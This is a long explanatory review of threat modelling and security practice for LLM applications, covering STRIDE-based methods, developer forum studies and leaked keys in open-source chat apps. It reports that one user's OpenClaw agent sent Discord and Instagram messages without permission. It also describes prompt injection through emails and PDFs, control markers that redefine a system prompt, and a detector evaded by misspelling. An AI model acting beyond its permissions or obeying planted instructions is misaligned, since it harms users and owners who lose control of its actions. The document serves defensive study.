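Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of symbol: external entities (people and systems outside the application), processes, data stores, and arrows for the data flowing between them. For the refund assistant, the customer is an external entity, the assistant and the refund tool are processes, and the order records are a data store. One arrow shows the email going to the assistant, and another shows the tool call going to the refund tool.

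Next, the team marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. According to Microsoft's guide *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, data that crosses such a boundary may need validation, and some of it should not cross at all. In the shop, the obvious boundary is between the customer's email and the assistant. The boundary between the assistant and the refund tool is easier to overlook, but it matters because the order number and amount in a tool call may have come from the email.

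The team then checks each part of the diagram against a list of threat types. The best-known list is STRIDE, named after the initials of its six categories. Microsoft (2007) described it on a developer blog as the way its staff classified threats. The company used to ask engineers to brainstorm, but found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the shop |
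|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | An attacker forges another customer's email address |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A planted sentence alters the assistant's notes on a customer |
| Repudiation | Doing something and later denying it | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and the shop has no log |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A reply includes someone else's address |
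| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading the system | Enormous attachments use up the shop's model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | A stranger's email triggers the €900 refund |

Prompt injection fits into STRIDE, and *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) classifies it as elevation of privilege. But a developer who has never heard of prompt injection could go through all six categories without thinking of it. Microsoft's guide warns that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. The newer methods add lists of attacks on AI to help developers consider attacks they might not think of themselves.

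The team cannot fix everything at once, so it ranks the threats, traditionally by multiplying severity by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argues against this for very large systems, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It recommends ranking threats by severity alone and using likelihood to choose the response, such as human review for rare failures and automatic controls for frequent ones. A shop that handles a few hundred emails a day has less reason to worry about one-in-a-million accidents, but it should still be wary of calling an attack unlikely, because an attacker can keep trying.

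Finally, the team chooses defences and assigns the work. Under Microsoft's guide, a threat model is unfinished until the team has created work items for the fixes and the tests. For the wrongful refund, one work item would be to make the refund tool reject orders that don't belong to the sender. Another would be to add a test that sends the attacker's email and confirms that no money moves.

### The company's system and the three methods

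The company's software reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports tailored to each customer. It runs on Microsoft's business software and uses OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. The researchers' diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. They count three of the processes as LLM-assisted, but their analysis covers four: handling PDFs, processing validated emails, preparing customer records and generating reports.

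To find suitable methods, they searched the literature in June 2025, screened 337 papers and kept eight. From these they chose three methods, all published in 2024 and each designed for a rather different system.

The AIaaS method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), in which researchers at Ericsson analysed AI services offered through future 6G mobile networks. The method groups what needs protection into data, models, environments and processes, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.

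ADMIn uses a catalogue of attacks on datasets, models and inputs, which lists prompt injection as an attack on inputs. Kumar and colleagues tried it on two image-recognition programs, one for identifying species and one for finding potholes. Neither accepted text prompts, so the trials could not test how well the method handles prompt injection.

ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagram editor with 72 symbols for AI-related assets, such as prompts and training data. The software looks up each asset in public catalogues of AI threats and suggests threats and countermeasures, and the user picks the relevant ones.

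### What the methods found in the PDF step

The PDF-processing step receives email attachments and sends out a processing status and some metadata about each one. A customer, or someone posing as one, could send a PDF with a hidden instruction for the model to misreport the document's contents.

Using AIaaS, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues identified three risks from the OWASP list at this step: leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data, and oversized or malicious files that exhaust computing resources. They did not record prompt injection, although AIaaS includes "evasion", which they define as manipulating outside input to change the model's behaviour or get around its intended logic. The hidden line does something very close to this. They assigned an OWASP category only when the match was clear, which probably explains why they did not count evasion as prompt injection. A security specialist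 might well have connected evasion to the malicious PDF, but a developer new to the subject probably would not have.

ADMIn pointed directly to prompt injection, poisoning and resource exhaustion. It also pointed to a possible leak through the outgoing metadata, but not through the processing status, which contains little worth stealing. For this step, ThreatFinderAI produced much the same list of threats, with the risk of a leak attached to both the PDF process and the metadata.

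The results for all four processes follow the same pattern:

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
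| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gaps matter more than the totals because they include improper output handling and excessive agency, the two weaknesses that let an injection do harm. A team that relied on ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI would learn that a PDF may contain instructions, but the results wouldn't prompt it to check what later steps do with the model's output or which actions that output can trigger. In the shop, the team would know to distrust the email but might never check whether the refund tool verifies who owns the order.

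A team might still find a defence marked "no" in the table. For example, ThreatFinderAI's catalogue lists monitoring and manual review of output as countermeasures to leaks, which could lead a team to add output checks. But the team would then be looking for confidential data and could easily miss a false figure.

The user's first choices in threat modelling can also cause a threat to be missed. Von der Assen and colleagues tried ThreatFinderAI at a legal advisory company that was considering an LLM to draft objection letters. The company named the confidentiality of customer data as its main goal. It considered the accuracy of the letters less critical because an adviser would check each one. Because the case files came from an outside service, the analysis set them aside and focused on customer information. The three remaining threats were all data leaks. Prompt injection was not among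 them, even though the model would read the case files, where an attacker would plant instructions.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a threat modelling method that first assesses how much harm each asset could suffer. It then estimates how likely that harm is, using attack trees, which break an attack down into the steps it requires. The researchers tried the method on a personal agent running on OpenClaw and estimated how far a network sandbox and restricted access would reduce the damage from a successful injection. Their analysis centres on limiting the agent's tools, but the trial was only a demonstration and gives little evidence of how a product team would cope with the method.

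### The development team's verdict

Seven members of the company's development team used a six-point scale to rate the three methods on seven criteria, including whether each had identified important threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven. Every method scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting the model too much.

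The team had not used any of the methods. The researchers did the analysis, kept the team informed, and gave them a written report to rate. Their effort ratings therefore reflect how laborious each method looked on paper. The report also listed which OWASP categories each method had covered, so it is unsurprising that the team's ratings broadly agreed with the coverage results.

Contrary to that explanation, the team rated AIaaS above ADMIn for finding relevant threats and for revealing ones they would have missed, even though only ADMIn had identified prompt injection. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that ADMIn devotes one of its three groups to attacks on models, which mattered less to a company that doesn't build its own. They also note that AIaaS describes its threats in more detail, which suggests that developers may value clear descriptions as much as a complete list.

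The written comments give more evidence about awareness. Team members consistently named prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services that "we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The team's product feeds outsiders' attachments to a model. This member's surprise shows that a developer can work on such a product without having given prompt injection much thought, though it doesn't show that the whole team was unaware.

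To make the methods usable, the team wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions, clear ownership, and a link to the tickets they already used to organise their work. The request for a link to tickets fits Microsoft's advice to turn each finding into a work item. It also suggests that better threat lists alone would not be enough, since a finding that never becomes a ticket is unlikely to change the product.

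### Keeping a threat model up to date

A threat model describes an application as it was when the team drew the diagram. If the shop later lets its assistant change delivery addresses, the old diagram won't show the new tool. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using an LLM to update the threat model as the application changes. The tool would collect design documents, earlier threat models and monitoring data, retrieve what is relevant, and have the LLM write a new version. Automatic checks would then score the result's quality, and people would review it. At publication, the researchers had tried only ChatGPT-3.5 on a description of a simple application.

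A year later, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reported a more substantial test of ThreMoLIA, using GPT-5 and two practice applications deliberately built with many security flaws. The applications were AzureGoat, a cloud system, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI support assistant. ThreMoLIA and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, were both given diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

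| Application | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA, basic run | ThreMoLIA, best result | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank | 63 | 46 | 58 | 35 |
| Both | 70 | 53 (76%) | 65 (93%) | 39 (56%) |

ThreMoLIA's best result for VulnBank covered all ten flaws in the bank's AI assistant and 55 of the other 60 flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered none of the ten and 39 of the 60. ThreMoLIA's best result combines two runs that had extra documentation, so the basic run is the fairer comparison.

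The score does not account for how many threats the tool listed. Adamov and colleagues reason that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and this holds for a design review. But a very long list would score well and be of little use to a team with two hours to discuss it. Each application was also tested at a single point in time, so the results do not show whether ThreMoLIA can keep a threat model current, which was the reason for proposing it.

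Ericsson is a partner in the project, and two of its employees co-authored the test. The tool will be evaluated at the company, according to *ThreMoLIA*, the project page of the Blekinge Institute of Technology (BTH). Adamov and colleagues describe telecommunications systems as the next step, so the published scores come from practice applications, not Ericsson's products.

### What a trial at one company can show

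There is little other industrial evidence. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review of 21 studies that used LLMs in secure software development, found only three on threat modelling and security planning. One examined a realistic cloud-based system in an organisation, but the review judged the evidence too concentrated in particular domains to generalise. These studies also use LLMs to help with threat modelling, and the system being analysed need not contain an LLM.

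The trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues mainly shows that outsiders can apply these methods to a real product and tell its developers something they consider new. It is weaker evidence that the methods themselves produced the findings, because no second group examined the same system with plain STRIDE or just read the OWASP list, which might have revealed prompt injection in an afternoon. The researchers also did not report attacking the system to confirm the threats or checking later whether the team had fixed anything.

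The trial also cannot show how common threat modelling is. The researchers brought the methods to the company and did the work, so even a perfect result would not show what its developers do when nobody is studying them, let alone what other companies do. For a sound estimate, researchers would need to take a random sample of released products and ask each team for a threat model dated before the release and the resulting tickets.

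## What developers ask and report in forums and issue trackers

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who asked questions or brought a threat model to a company. Developers also write about their work without being asked, when they seek help on forums such as Stack Overflow or report faults in issue trackers, the public lists of problems and requests that open-source projects keep on GitHub. These posts record only what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down, so they are a poor guide to problems that went unnoticed or that people reported in private.

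### Security is a small share of the questions

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, collected 29,057 posts from OpenAI's developer forum and sorted a random sample of 2,364 by hand. Security and privacy accounted for 1.5% of the difficulties, or roughly 35 posts. Cost accounted for 3.6%, rate limits for 3.2%, and connecting a model to a custom application for 17.0%.

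In the security posts that Chen and colleagues describe, developers mostly ask what happens to their own data and keys. One developer worried about the files they uploaded, and another asked whether using the service on an internal network could leak data. None of these examples is about prompt injection, which the researchers themselves raise as something model providers should defend against.

Alam, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Developer Challenges on Large Language Models*, used software to group posts with similar meanings. They found 17 topics in 26,474 posts from the same forum and nine in 8,593 posts from Stack Overflow. None of the topics was security. At Chen and colleagues' rate of 1.5%, the forum posts would include about 400 on security, more than the 345 in the forum's smallest topic. These were probably grouped with other posts about the same product or feature. For example,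 one post in the plugin development topic is about whether an unverified plugin was malware.

One developer on Stack Overflow asked why an agent returned the input for an action instead of running it, and another complained that an agent did not always use its tool correctly. These developers were trying to get their agents to work, which normally comes before working out how to restrict them.

*What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven topics in 3,191 Stack Overflow questions about agents, none of them specifically about security. The closest is a subtopic on execution policies and human control, which accounts for about 4% of the questions.

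Many questions went unresolved. Only 8.98% of the posts in Chen and colleagues' study had an accepted solution, and 54% had fewer than three replies. On Stack Overflow, Alam and colleagues found that 79% of posts were unresolved, as were 91% of those about agents and tools. Asgari and colleagues report that 83% had no accepted answer, compared with 48% in an earlier study of general security questions on the site.

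These figures somewhat overstate how often questions are neglected. An answer counts as accepted only if the asker marks it, and many askers leave once their code works. The studies also don't measure answer rates for LLM security questions separately, so they can't show that these questions are answered less often than others.

### From 1% to 14%

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) report a much higher share in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*. They used Hugging Face, a website where people publish and discuss AI models. They took the 687,653 models with at least one like and one download in January 2025 and followed links in the models' descriptions to projects on GitHub. After removing bot posts, they had 205,667 discussions from Hugging Face and 2,022,955 items from GitHub, including proposed code changes as well as issues and discussions.

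Many of these projects are not applications. They include image generators, speech recognisers and programming libraries such as TensorFlow. Nguyen and colleagues found likely security posts in 4,636 projects. Of these, 1,932 were listed under text generation, and some of those are only models that a developer could build on. A private project such as the shop's refund assistant would not appear in the data.

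A search for words such as "security", "vulnerability" and "CVE" matched 24,214 posts, or 1.1% of those searched. Keyword searches miss posts that describe security problems in other words, and they also match irrelevant posts. The researchers read the 252 matches from Hugging Face and found that only 80 were about security.

They therefore labelled 723 posts by hand and used them to train a classifier based on distilBERT, a small language model. The classifier marked another 312,423 posts as security-related. With the 445 that the researchers had confirmed by hand, the total is 312,868, or 14.0% of the collection.

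To test the classifier, the researchers labelled another 100 posts that contained none of the keywords. Eighteen were about security. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) on these posts was 0.79. This measures how well its answers agree with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

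TP is the number of security posts it marks, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of other posts it correctly leaves unmarked, and FP is the number it marks by mistake.

A score of 0.79 is good, but a classifier can get it by marking too many posts or too few. If it found 14 of the 18 security posts and wrongly marked two others, it would score (14 × 80 − 2 × 4) / √(16 × 18 × 82 × 84), which is 0.79. If it found all 18 and wrongly marked eight others, it would also score 0.79, but it would mark 26 posts in a hundred instead of 16. Eighteen security posts is also a very small test sample. Even if the classifier found exactly 14 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 91%.

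There are two ways to check the 14%. Nguyen and colleagues discarded 116 of the posts they drew for closer reading, or 13.3%, as false alarms. Removing the same proportion from the total leaves about 271,000 posts, or 12%, before adding any that the classifier missed. The test posts give a second estimate, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Of the 100 without keywords, 18 were about security, so if these posts are typical, the share among all posts without keywords is between 12% and 27%.

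On GitHub, the classifier marked 15% of posts as security-related, close to the 17% that people found in the test sample. On Hugging Face it marked only 4%, although people had labelled seven of the 35 test posts (20%) as security-related. This gap is unlikely to be chance. Either the 35 posts were unusual, or the classifier misses many more posts on Hugging Face than its test score suggests. The total is less affected because Hugging Face supplied only 9% of the collection. It seems safe to say that keywords miss most of the posts that the researchers would call security-related, but 14% is only a rough estimate of their share.

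### What counts as a security post

The definition matters at least as much as the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues include accidental conditions that undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, so a crash can count even when no attacker is involved. This helps explain why their share is so much higher than the 1.5% in Chen and colleagues' study, although the two studies also drew on different communities.

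The researchers read 753 confirmed security posts closely and identified 32 types of issue, which they sorted into 11 groups. A post could belong to several groups.

| Group of issues | Mentions | Share of posts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible software | 325 | 34.5% | A model crashes on an unrecognised file type |
| Code execution | 229 | 22.6% | Opening a model file runs code hidden in it |
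| Dependencies | 201 | 24.0% | Antivirus software finds a trojan in a downloaded package |
| Deployment | 182 | 21.7% | A start-up option exposes the program to the internet |
| Memory and resources | 162 | 17.9% | A model gradually uses up the graphics card's memory |
| External services | 138 | 16.9% | An access token has far too many permissions |
| Model output | 101 | 10.8% | A model writes code with known flaws |
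| Model input and prompts | 63 | 7.6% | Disguised control markers redefine the system prompt |
| Data exposure | 48 | 6.0% | A reply seems to contain another user's conversation |
| Communication | 47 | 6.2% | A program relies on outdated certificates |
| Data integrity | 29 | 3.7% | A training dataset contains phishing links |

Incompatibility was the most frequent issue. Unsafe deserialisation was also prominent, with 85 mentions. It occurs when a program loads a saved file in a way that can run code hidden inside it. Python's pickle format, which many AI projects have used for models, has this weakness.

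Posts about prompt injection are in the group on model input, which covers about 57 of the 753 posts. That group also includes manipulated images and badly designed prompt templates, so at most about 57 posts concern prompt injection. One template marked the user's turn with ordinary text instead of a special token, so an attacker could type the same text and have the model mistake what followed for a system instruction. Other users found that they could get a malicious prompt past a published injection detector just by misspelling it.

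Model output came up in about 81 posts. Some were about harmful output, such as code for keyloggers or ransomware. Others were about models that repeated themselves until the service crashed, or filters that blocked harmless replies. These are mostly complaints about what a model produces, which is a separate issue from output validation. An application that runs whatever the model writes without checking it is unsafe even if every reply so far has been harmless.

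Nguyen and colleagues read 368 posts from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, although about 97% of the posts they had identified came from GitHub. As estimates for all the identified posts, the combined percentages therefore give far too much weight to issues that are common on Hugging Face.

### Why models and data have so few fixes

The same 753 posts contained 24 types of solution. The largest group, with 192 mentions, was managing dependencies, mainly by upgrading, removing or replacing vulnerable packages. Safer coding had 153 mentions, including checking input and switching from pickle to safetensors, a safer model format. Safer deployment, such as running a program without administrator rights, had 124.

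Solutions for models and data were much rarer.

| Theme | Mentions of issues | Mentions of solutions | Solutions per 100 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that developers treat models and data as black boxes. Developers can replace a vulnerable package with the corrected version the same day, but they usually can't retrain a downloaded model that leaks data or follows planted instructions, and they may not know what it was trained on. So they rewrite the prompt, or add a filter that stops some bad replies without changing the model. Researchers have proposed more direct remedies, such as training on hostile examples and tracking where data came from, but Nguyen and colleagues say these are not yet practical tools.

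This is convincing, but the table makes the situation look slightly worse than it is, because a model's weakness can sometimes be fixed in ordinary code, and the researchers would count that fix under another theme. In their example from TensorFlow, an attacker could deceive a model with a specially prepared image, and the proposed fix was to validate the input parameters in ordinary code.

### About one CVE number per thousand discussions

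Nguyen and colleagues could link only 320 of the 312,868 discussions (about 0.1%) to a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. They conclude that public discussions reveal many security issues that are missing from formal records.

Developers can be the first to identify an attack through their discussions. After attackers put a hidden cryptocurrency miner into a package from Ultralytics, developers noticed a problem with the published version and worked out what had happened in a GitHub thread with more than 150 interactions. Developers of other projects that used the package posted warnings in their own issue trackers.

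But the gap does not mean that 99.9% of vulnerabilities go unrecorded, because much of the collection consists of posts that would not normally qualify for a CVE number, such as reports of a model running out of memory or questions about whether a download is safe. A CVE number identifies a specific flaw in a specific product, and one flaw can produce dozens of posts, as happened with Ultralytics. For a meaningful comparison, researchers would have to pick out the posts that describe an exploitable flaw, merge the duplicates, and look for matching CVE numbers. Confirmed flaws are easier to study in published advisories, such as those that Shifat and colleagues classified.

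### Reports about agents

Studies of agent projects' issue trackers have mostly been about getting agents to work. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) covers every issue from January 2023 to March 2026 in five popular frameworks, including LangChain and AutoGen, but it focuses on functional and usability problems. Asgari and colleagues sorted 64,098 issues from 18 agent projects into 13 topics, none of which was security.

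The topic closest to security is friction over policies and templates, which includes guardrails and validation rules. It accounts for 8.9% of the issues, and 44.9% of these were still open, compared with 12.5% of all issues. The higher share may reflect how a few projects run their trackers rather than neglect of guardrails by maintainers. The topic was especially common in document search projects, and in RAGFlow, the most popular of these, nearly half of all issues were open.

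*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines security issues in the tracker of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can read its owner's files, run commands and send messages. Only 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security described a concrete security concern, so a project's own labels are hardly more reliable than keywords.

The researchers also searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and kept 162, or about 0.6%. They checked 200 of the posts their filter had rejected and found none about security. With a sample of that size, up to 1.5% of the rejected posts, or about 360, could still be about security. The true share could therefore be as high as about 2%, still far below 14%. Akhond and colleagues kept only posts with a concrete security concern, so ordinary crashes did not inflate the count.

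The study identified 521 instances of known types of software weakness across Reddit and GitHub. Access control accounted for 35%, exposure of sensitive data for 18% and injection for 17%. One user reported that their assistant had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The injection category combines prompt injection, which was more prominent on Reddit, with ordinary input flaws, which were more common on GitHub, so the 17% doesn't measure prompt injection alone. The reports do show that some people who use agents know about the danger of prompt injection.

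The Reddit comments contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Limiting access accounted for 27%, isolating the agent from the rest of the machine for 17%, and human approval and oversight for 10%. Output validation was not one of the seven categories of suggestion, although some of it may be included under monitoring and runtime defence. Akhond and colleagues infer that users often have to make up for missing safeguards. That may be true, but it concerns the people who run OpenClaw more than the developers who write it.

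### What silence can mean

The simplest explanation for a tracker without security reports is that the project has no serious security problem. A program that only classifies tables of numbers has fewer ways to do harm than an agent that can run commands. Nguyen and colleagues found few security posts in such projects, but they could not tell whether the projects were less risky or people were reporting fewer of the problems.

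Developers may also be unaware of a problem. This is especially likely with a missing safeguard because, unlike a crash, it produces no error message to paste into a forum. For example, a refund tool that never checks who owns an order works in every test with an honest customer, so its developer has no reason to ask about the missing check until someone uses the tool to steal money.

A security problem may be missing from a public tracker because people reported it privately. Describing an unfixed flaw in public also tells attackers about it, so many projects publish a security policy that asks people to contact the maintainers directly. A well-run project may therefore have far fewer public security reports than a careless one. Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out private disclosures and failures that nobody noticed.

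Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart using other records. If a project has published advisories for flaws that its tracker never mentioned, people probably reported them privately. If it has neither advisories nor issues, someone has to read the code or attack the running program to find out whether there was anything to report.

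## Logins, keys and stored conversations in open-source LLM applications

Open-source projects publish their code and setup instructions, so researchers can check some security practices without relying on what developers report. In *Rising Fast, Prone to Risk* (2025), Gomez-Rangel, Vazquez and colleagues did this for 89 popular applications on GitHub. They recorded how the applications were built, who could log in, and what happened to keys and conversations.

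### Eighty-nine popular applications

The researchers searched GitHub for projects tagged with terms such as "llm", "chatgpt" and "openai", and kept those with over 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. They then removed tutorials, lists of links, software for building or running models, and projects whose documentation was not in English. Projects also had to depend on an LLM for their main function, as a document chatbot does, so an email program with an added summary button would not qualify. *Security in the Wild*, a follow-up study of the same 89 applications by Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu, explains that each author reviewed the candidates independently before they agreed on a list.

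For each application, the researchers recorded design features, such as which models it used and whether it kept logs, as well as its login method, user permissions, file uploads and telemetry (the collection of usage data). A program gathered this information from documentation, configuration files and code, and the researchers inspected it by hand. They did not record output validation, tool permissions, sandboxes or defences against prompt injection, so the study can't show how common these are.

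| Feature | Applications |
|---|---|
| Uses API keys | 79 of 89 |
| Tells users to keep API keys in environment variables | 55 of those 79 |
| Accepts personal files | 54 of 89 |
| Caches earlier results for reuse | 50 of 89 |
| Supports more than one user | 37 of 89 |
| Logs queries or replies | 32 of 89 |
| States that it collects telemetry | 24 of 89 |
| Has no access control | 20 of 89 |
| Offers two-factor authentication | 1 of 89 |

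An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a model provider, and anyone who obtains it can spend the customer's money. Developers can keep the key out of their published code by storing it in an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. Of the applications that use keys, 55 (70%) recommend this method. The other 24 don't necessarily handle keys badly, since an application can also ask for the key on a settings page. The count is based on documentation, which is easier to check than users' behavior, and some users of the 55 applications will ignore the advice.

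### An API key is not a login

Of the 54 applications that can run a model on the user's own computer, 20 (37%) have no access control. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues give no matching count for the 35 applications that don't support local models, so the total for the whole sample may be higher than 20.

The number of applications with access control depends on how the term is defined. The most common authentication method, found in 22 applications, was the user's own API key. The key lets the model provider bill the user, but it doesn't by itself let the application determine whose conversations to display. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that fewer than a quarter of the projects implement access control, which would leave at least 67 without it. Both figures can be right only if the second uses a stricter definition.

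A missing login is often reasonable. Fifty-two of the applications support only one user, and on a personal laptop the computer's own login keeps strangers out. But two of the 20 applications without access control support several users. More may end up being shared because 22 of the 89 applications come packaged with Docker, which makes it easy to move an application from a laptop to a server.

### Figures that do not add up

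Several of the paper's numbers contradict each other.

| Subject | Printed figures | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 312 projects found, 122 excluded, then another 52, leaving 89 | The subtraction leaves 138, and the reasons listed for the 122 cover only 71 |
| Telemetry | 24 applications, given as 27.27% and later as 15% | 24 of 89 is 27.0%, while 15% would be about 13 applications |
| Caching or logging | 82 applications do one or both | This is 50 plus 32, which assumes that no application does both |
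| Team use | 16 applications, later 15 | The paper does not explain the difference |
| Purpose | Six categories for the 89 applications | The categories contain only 58 |

The selection figures would add up if the search had found 212 projects and the first round had excluded 71, so the reported numbers may contain misprints. For telemetry, the count of 24 is more believable than the 15%, because the researchers report nine cases among developer tools alone. The number of applications that cache, log or do both could be from 50 to 82, and would be about 64 if logging is equally common among applications that cache and those that don't.

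The missing purposes matter for the paper's claim that an application's function shapes its security. One category, agents that retrieve documents and work through several steps, has only four members, too few to say much about such agents in general. The other errors don't invalidate counts such as 55 of 79, but they are a good reason to treat them as approximate until someone recounts from the researchers' published data.

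### From one laptop to a shared server

Suppose a clerk at the online shop installs a chat application on a laptop. The application saves conversations in a folder and the API key in a configuration file. This is safe enough as long as only the clerk can log in to the laptop.

The shop then moves the application to a server so that five clerks can use it through their browsers. The application now keeps all their conversations in one folder and can open any file in it, whichever clerk is asking. Unless the code checks who owns a conversation, one clerk may be able to read another's. The application has become unsafe even though its code hasn't changed, because it relied on the laptop's login to keep other people out. The refund tool also failed to check ownership, but in this case no one has to mislead the model to exploit the flaw.

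Gomez-Rangel and colleagues noticed that ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with various models, supported several users but stored their histories locally, so people who shared a server could find and read each other's conversations. NVD's *CVE-2024-4520* (2024), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that in a version from April 2024, any user on the server could read any other user's history without the victim doing anything. According to the entry, the cause was the way the application handled histories, so stricter file permissions on the server might not have fixed it.

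Gomez-Rangel and colleagues say the application followed best practice by storing API keys in config.json. But an earlier entry, NVD's *CVE-2024-2217* (2024), records that attackers could download this file, which contained API keys and users' credentials, without authorisation, even when the application required a login. Putting keys in a separate file keeps them out of the code, but the application must also block downloads of that file.

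Applications other than ChuanhuChatGPT had similar flaws. The follow-up study found 21 security advisories for ten of the 89 applications. Five of the advisories concerned weak authorisation or authentication, or access to other people's records.

SillyTavern, another chat interface, lets several people share a server and protect their accounts with passwords. Its *Multi-user mode* documentation warns that these passwords "are not a security feature", because the server stores chats and API keys in plain text. It tells people not to run the application on a public server or with users they don't trust. The warning is clear, but a survey that recorded only whether an application had passwords would miss it.

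### A database password in a configuration file

ChatGPT Web Share lets several people use one paid ChatGPT account and stores their conversations in a database. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found the database's user name and password ("password") in plain text in one of the project's configuration templates. They object that anyone who sees the file learns the password, that the project is public and has hundreds of copies, and that the connection to the database is unencrypted.

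The project's setup guide, ChatGPT Web Share's *Quick Start*, makes this look less serious. The person installing the application sets a password in an environment variable, and a command writes it to the configuration file. The word "password" is only a sample value, although anyone who copies the command unchanged will have that as their password. The guide's default settings also don't open the database to outside connections, and the unencrypted traffic runs between two programs on the same server, so an attacker would normally need some access to that server first.

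The chosen password still ends up in a readable file. On a laptop, anyone who could open that file could probably read the conversations anyway. On a shared server, the password might leak through another user or a badly protected backup, giving access to everyone's conversations. This application's guide uses an environment variable and the password is still stored in plain text, so counting advice about environment variables is a limited measure of how safely secrets are stored.

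The researchers also criticise how much administrators can see. ChatGPT Web Share's website lists administrators' ability to read users' conversations, including deleted ones, as a feature, although users can't see each other's. A company may have a legitimate reason to audit such conversations, but people who press "delete" will reasonably expect them to disappear. This conflict does not arise on a personal laptop, where the user and the administrator are the same person.

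### Secrets in published applications

*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public AI applications hosted on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. Many of the applications do not use an LLM. The study found 3,418 different secrets, such as keys, written into the code or packaged files of 4,846 applications (0.5%).

That share may be low partly because most of these applications have no secrets to leak. Only 14% of those on Hugging Face used the platform's own system for storing secrets. The most common type of leaked secret was a private encryption key, not a key for an LLM service. But a single leaked secret can appear in many applications. The packaged files of an official Replicate application contained an access token belonging to the company's team, and the same token turned up in 76 other applications.

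Gu and colleagues also found 65 applications with login passwords written into the code. One was a tool from Wichita State University that helps students choose their majors. Anyone who read its code could find the administrator's password and use it to see what students had submitted.

Connections to outside tools are another source of leaks. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of which were valid. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. The company partly blames popular setup guides that recommend putting keys directly into configuration files, so developers may leak their keys by following official instructions.

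The count does not show how common the mistake is, because it leaves out configuration files without secrets. But *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. Fifty-three percent relied on fixed keys or tokens, which usually work until someone cancels them, while 8.5% used OAuth, which can grant temporary, limited access. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes a published Excel server that contained a valid key for Google's Gemini, so strangers could use the model at the owner's expense.

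Trends in these leaks are harder to measure. According to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026), GitGuardian found that leaks of AI-service secrets rose by 81% in 2025, compared with 34% for all secrets. The faster rise may simply reflect developers' greater use of AI services. The 34% figure compares 28.65 million secrets in 2025 with about 21 million in 2024, but *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites an earlier GitGuardian figure of 23.8 million for 2024, which would make the rise about 20%. GitGuardian may have changed its counting method, so even its percentages are rough.

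### Logs that strangers can read

A developer can keep a secret out of the code and still reveal it by printing it to a log. Hugging Face showed the log button only to an application's developer, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could retrieve the logs of any public application another way. Their scanner flagged 936 applications that stored secrets as the platform recommended but seemed to print them to the log. They checked 500 of these and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among all 936. Many of the false alarms were applications that printed only part of a key, or printed it only when something went wrong.

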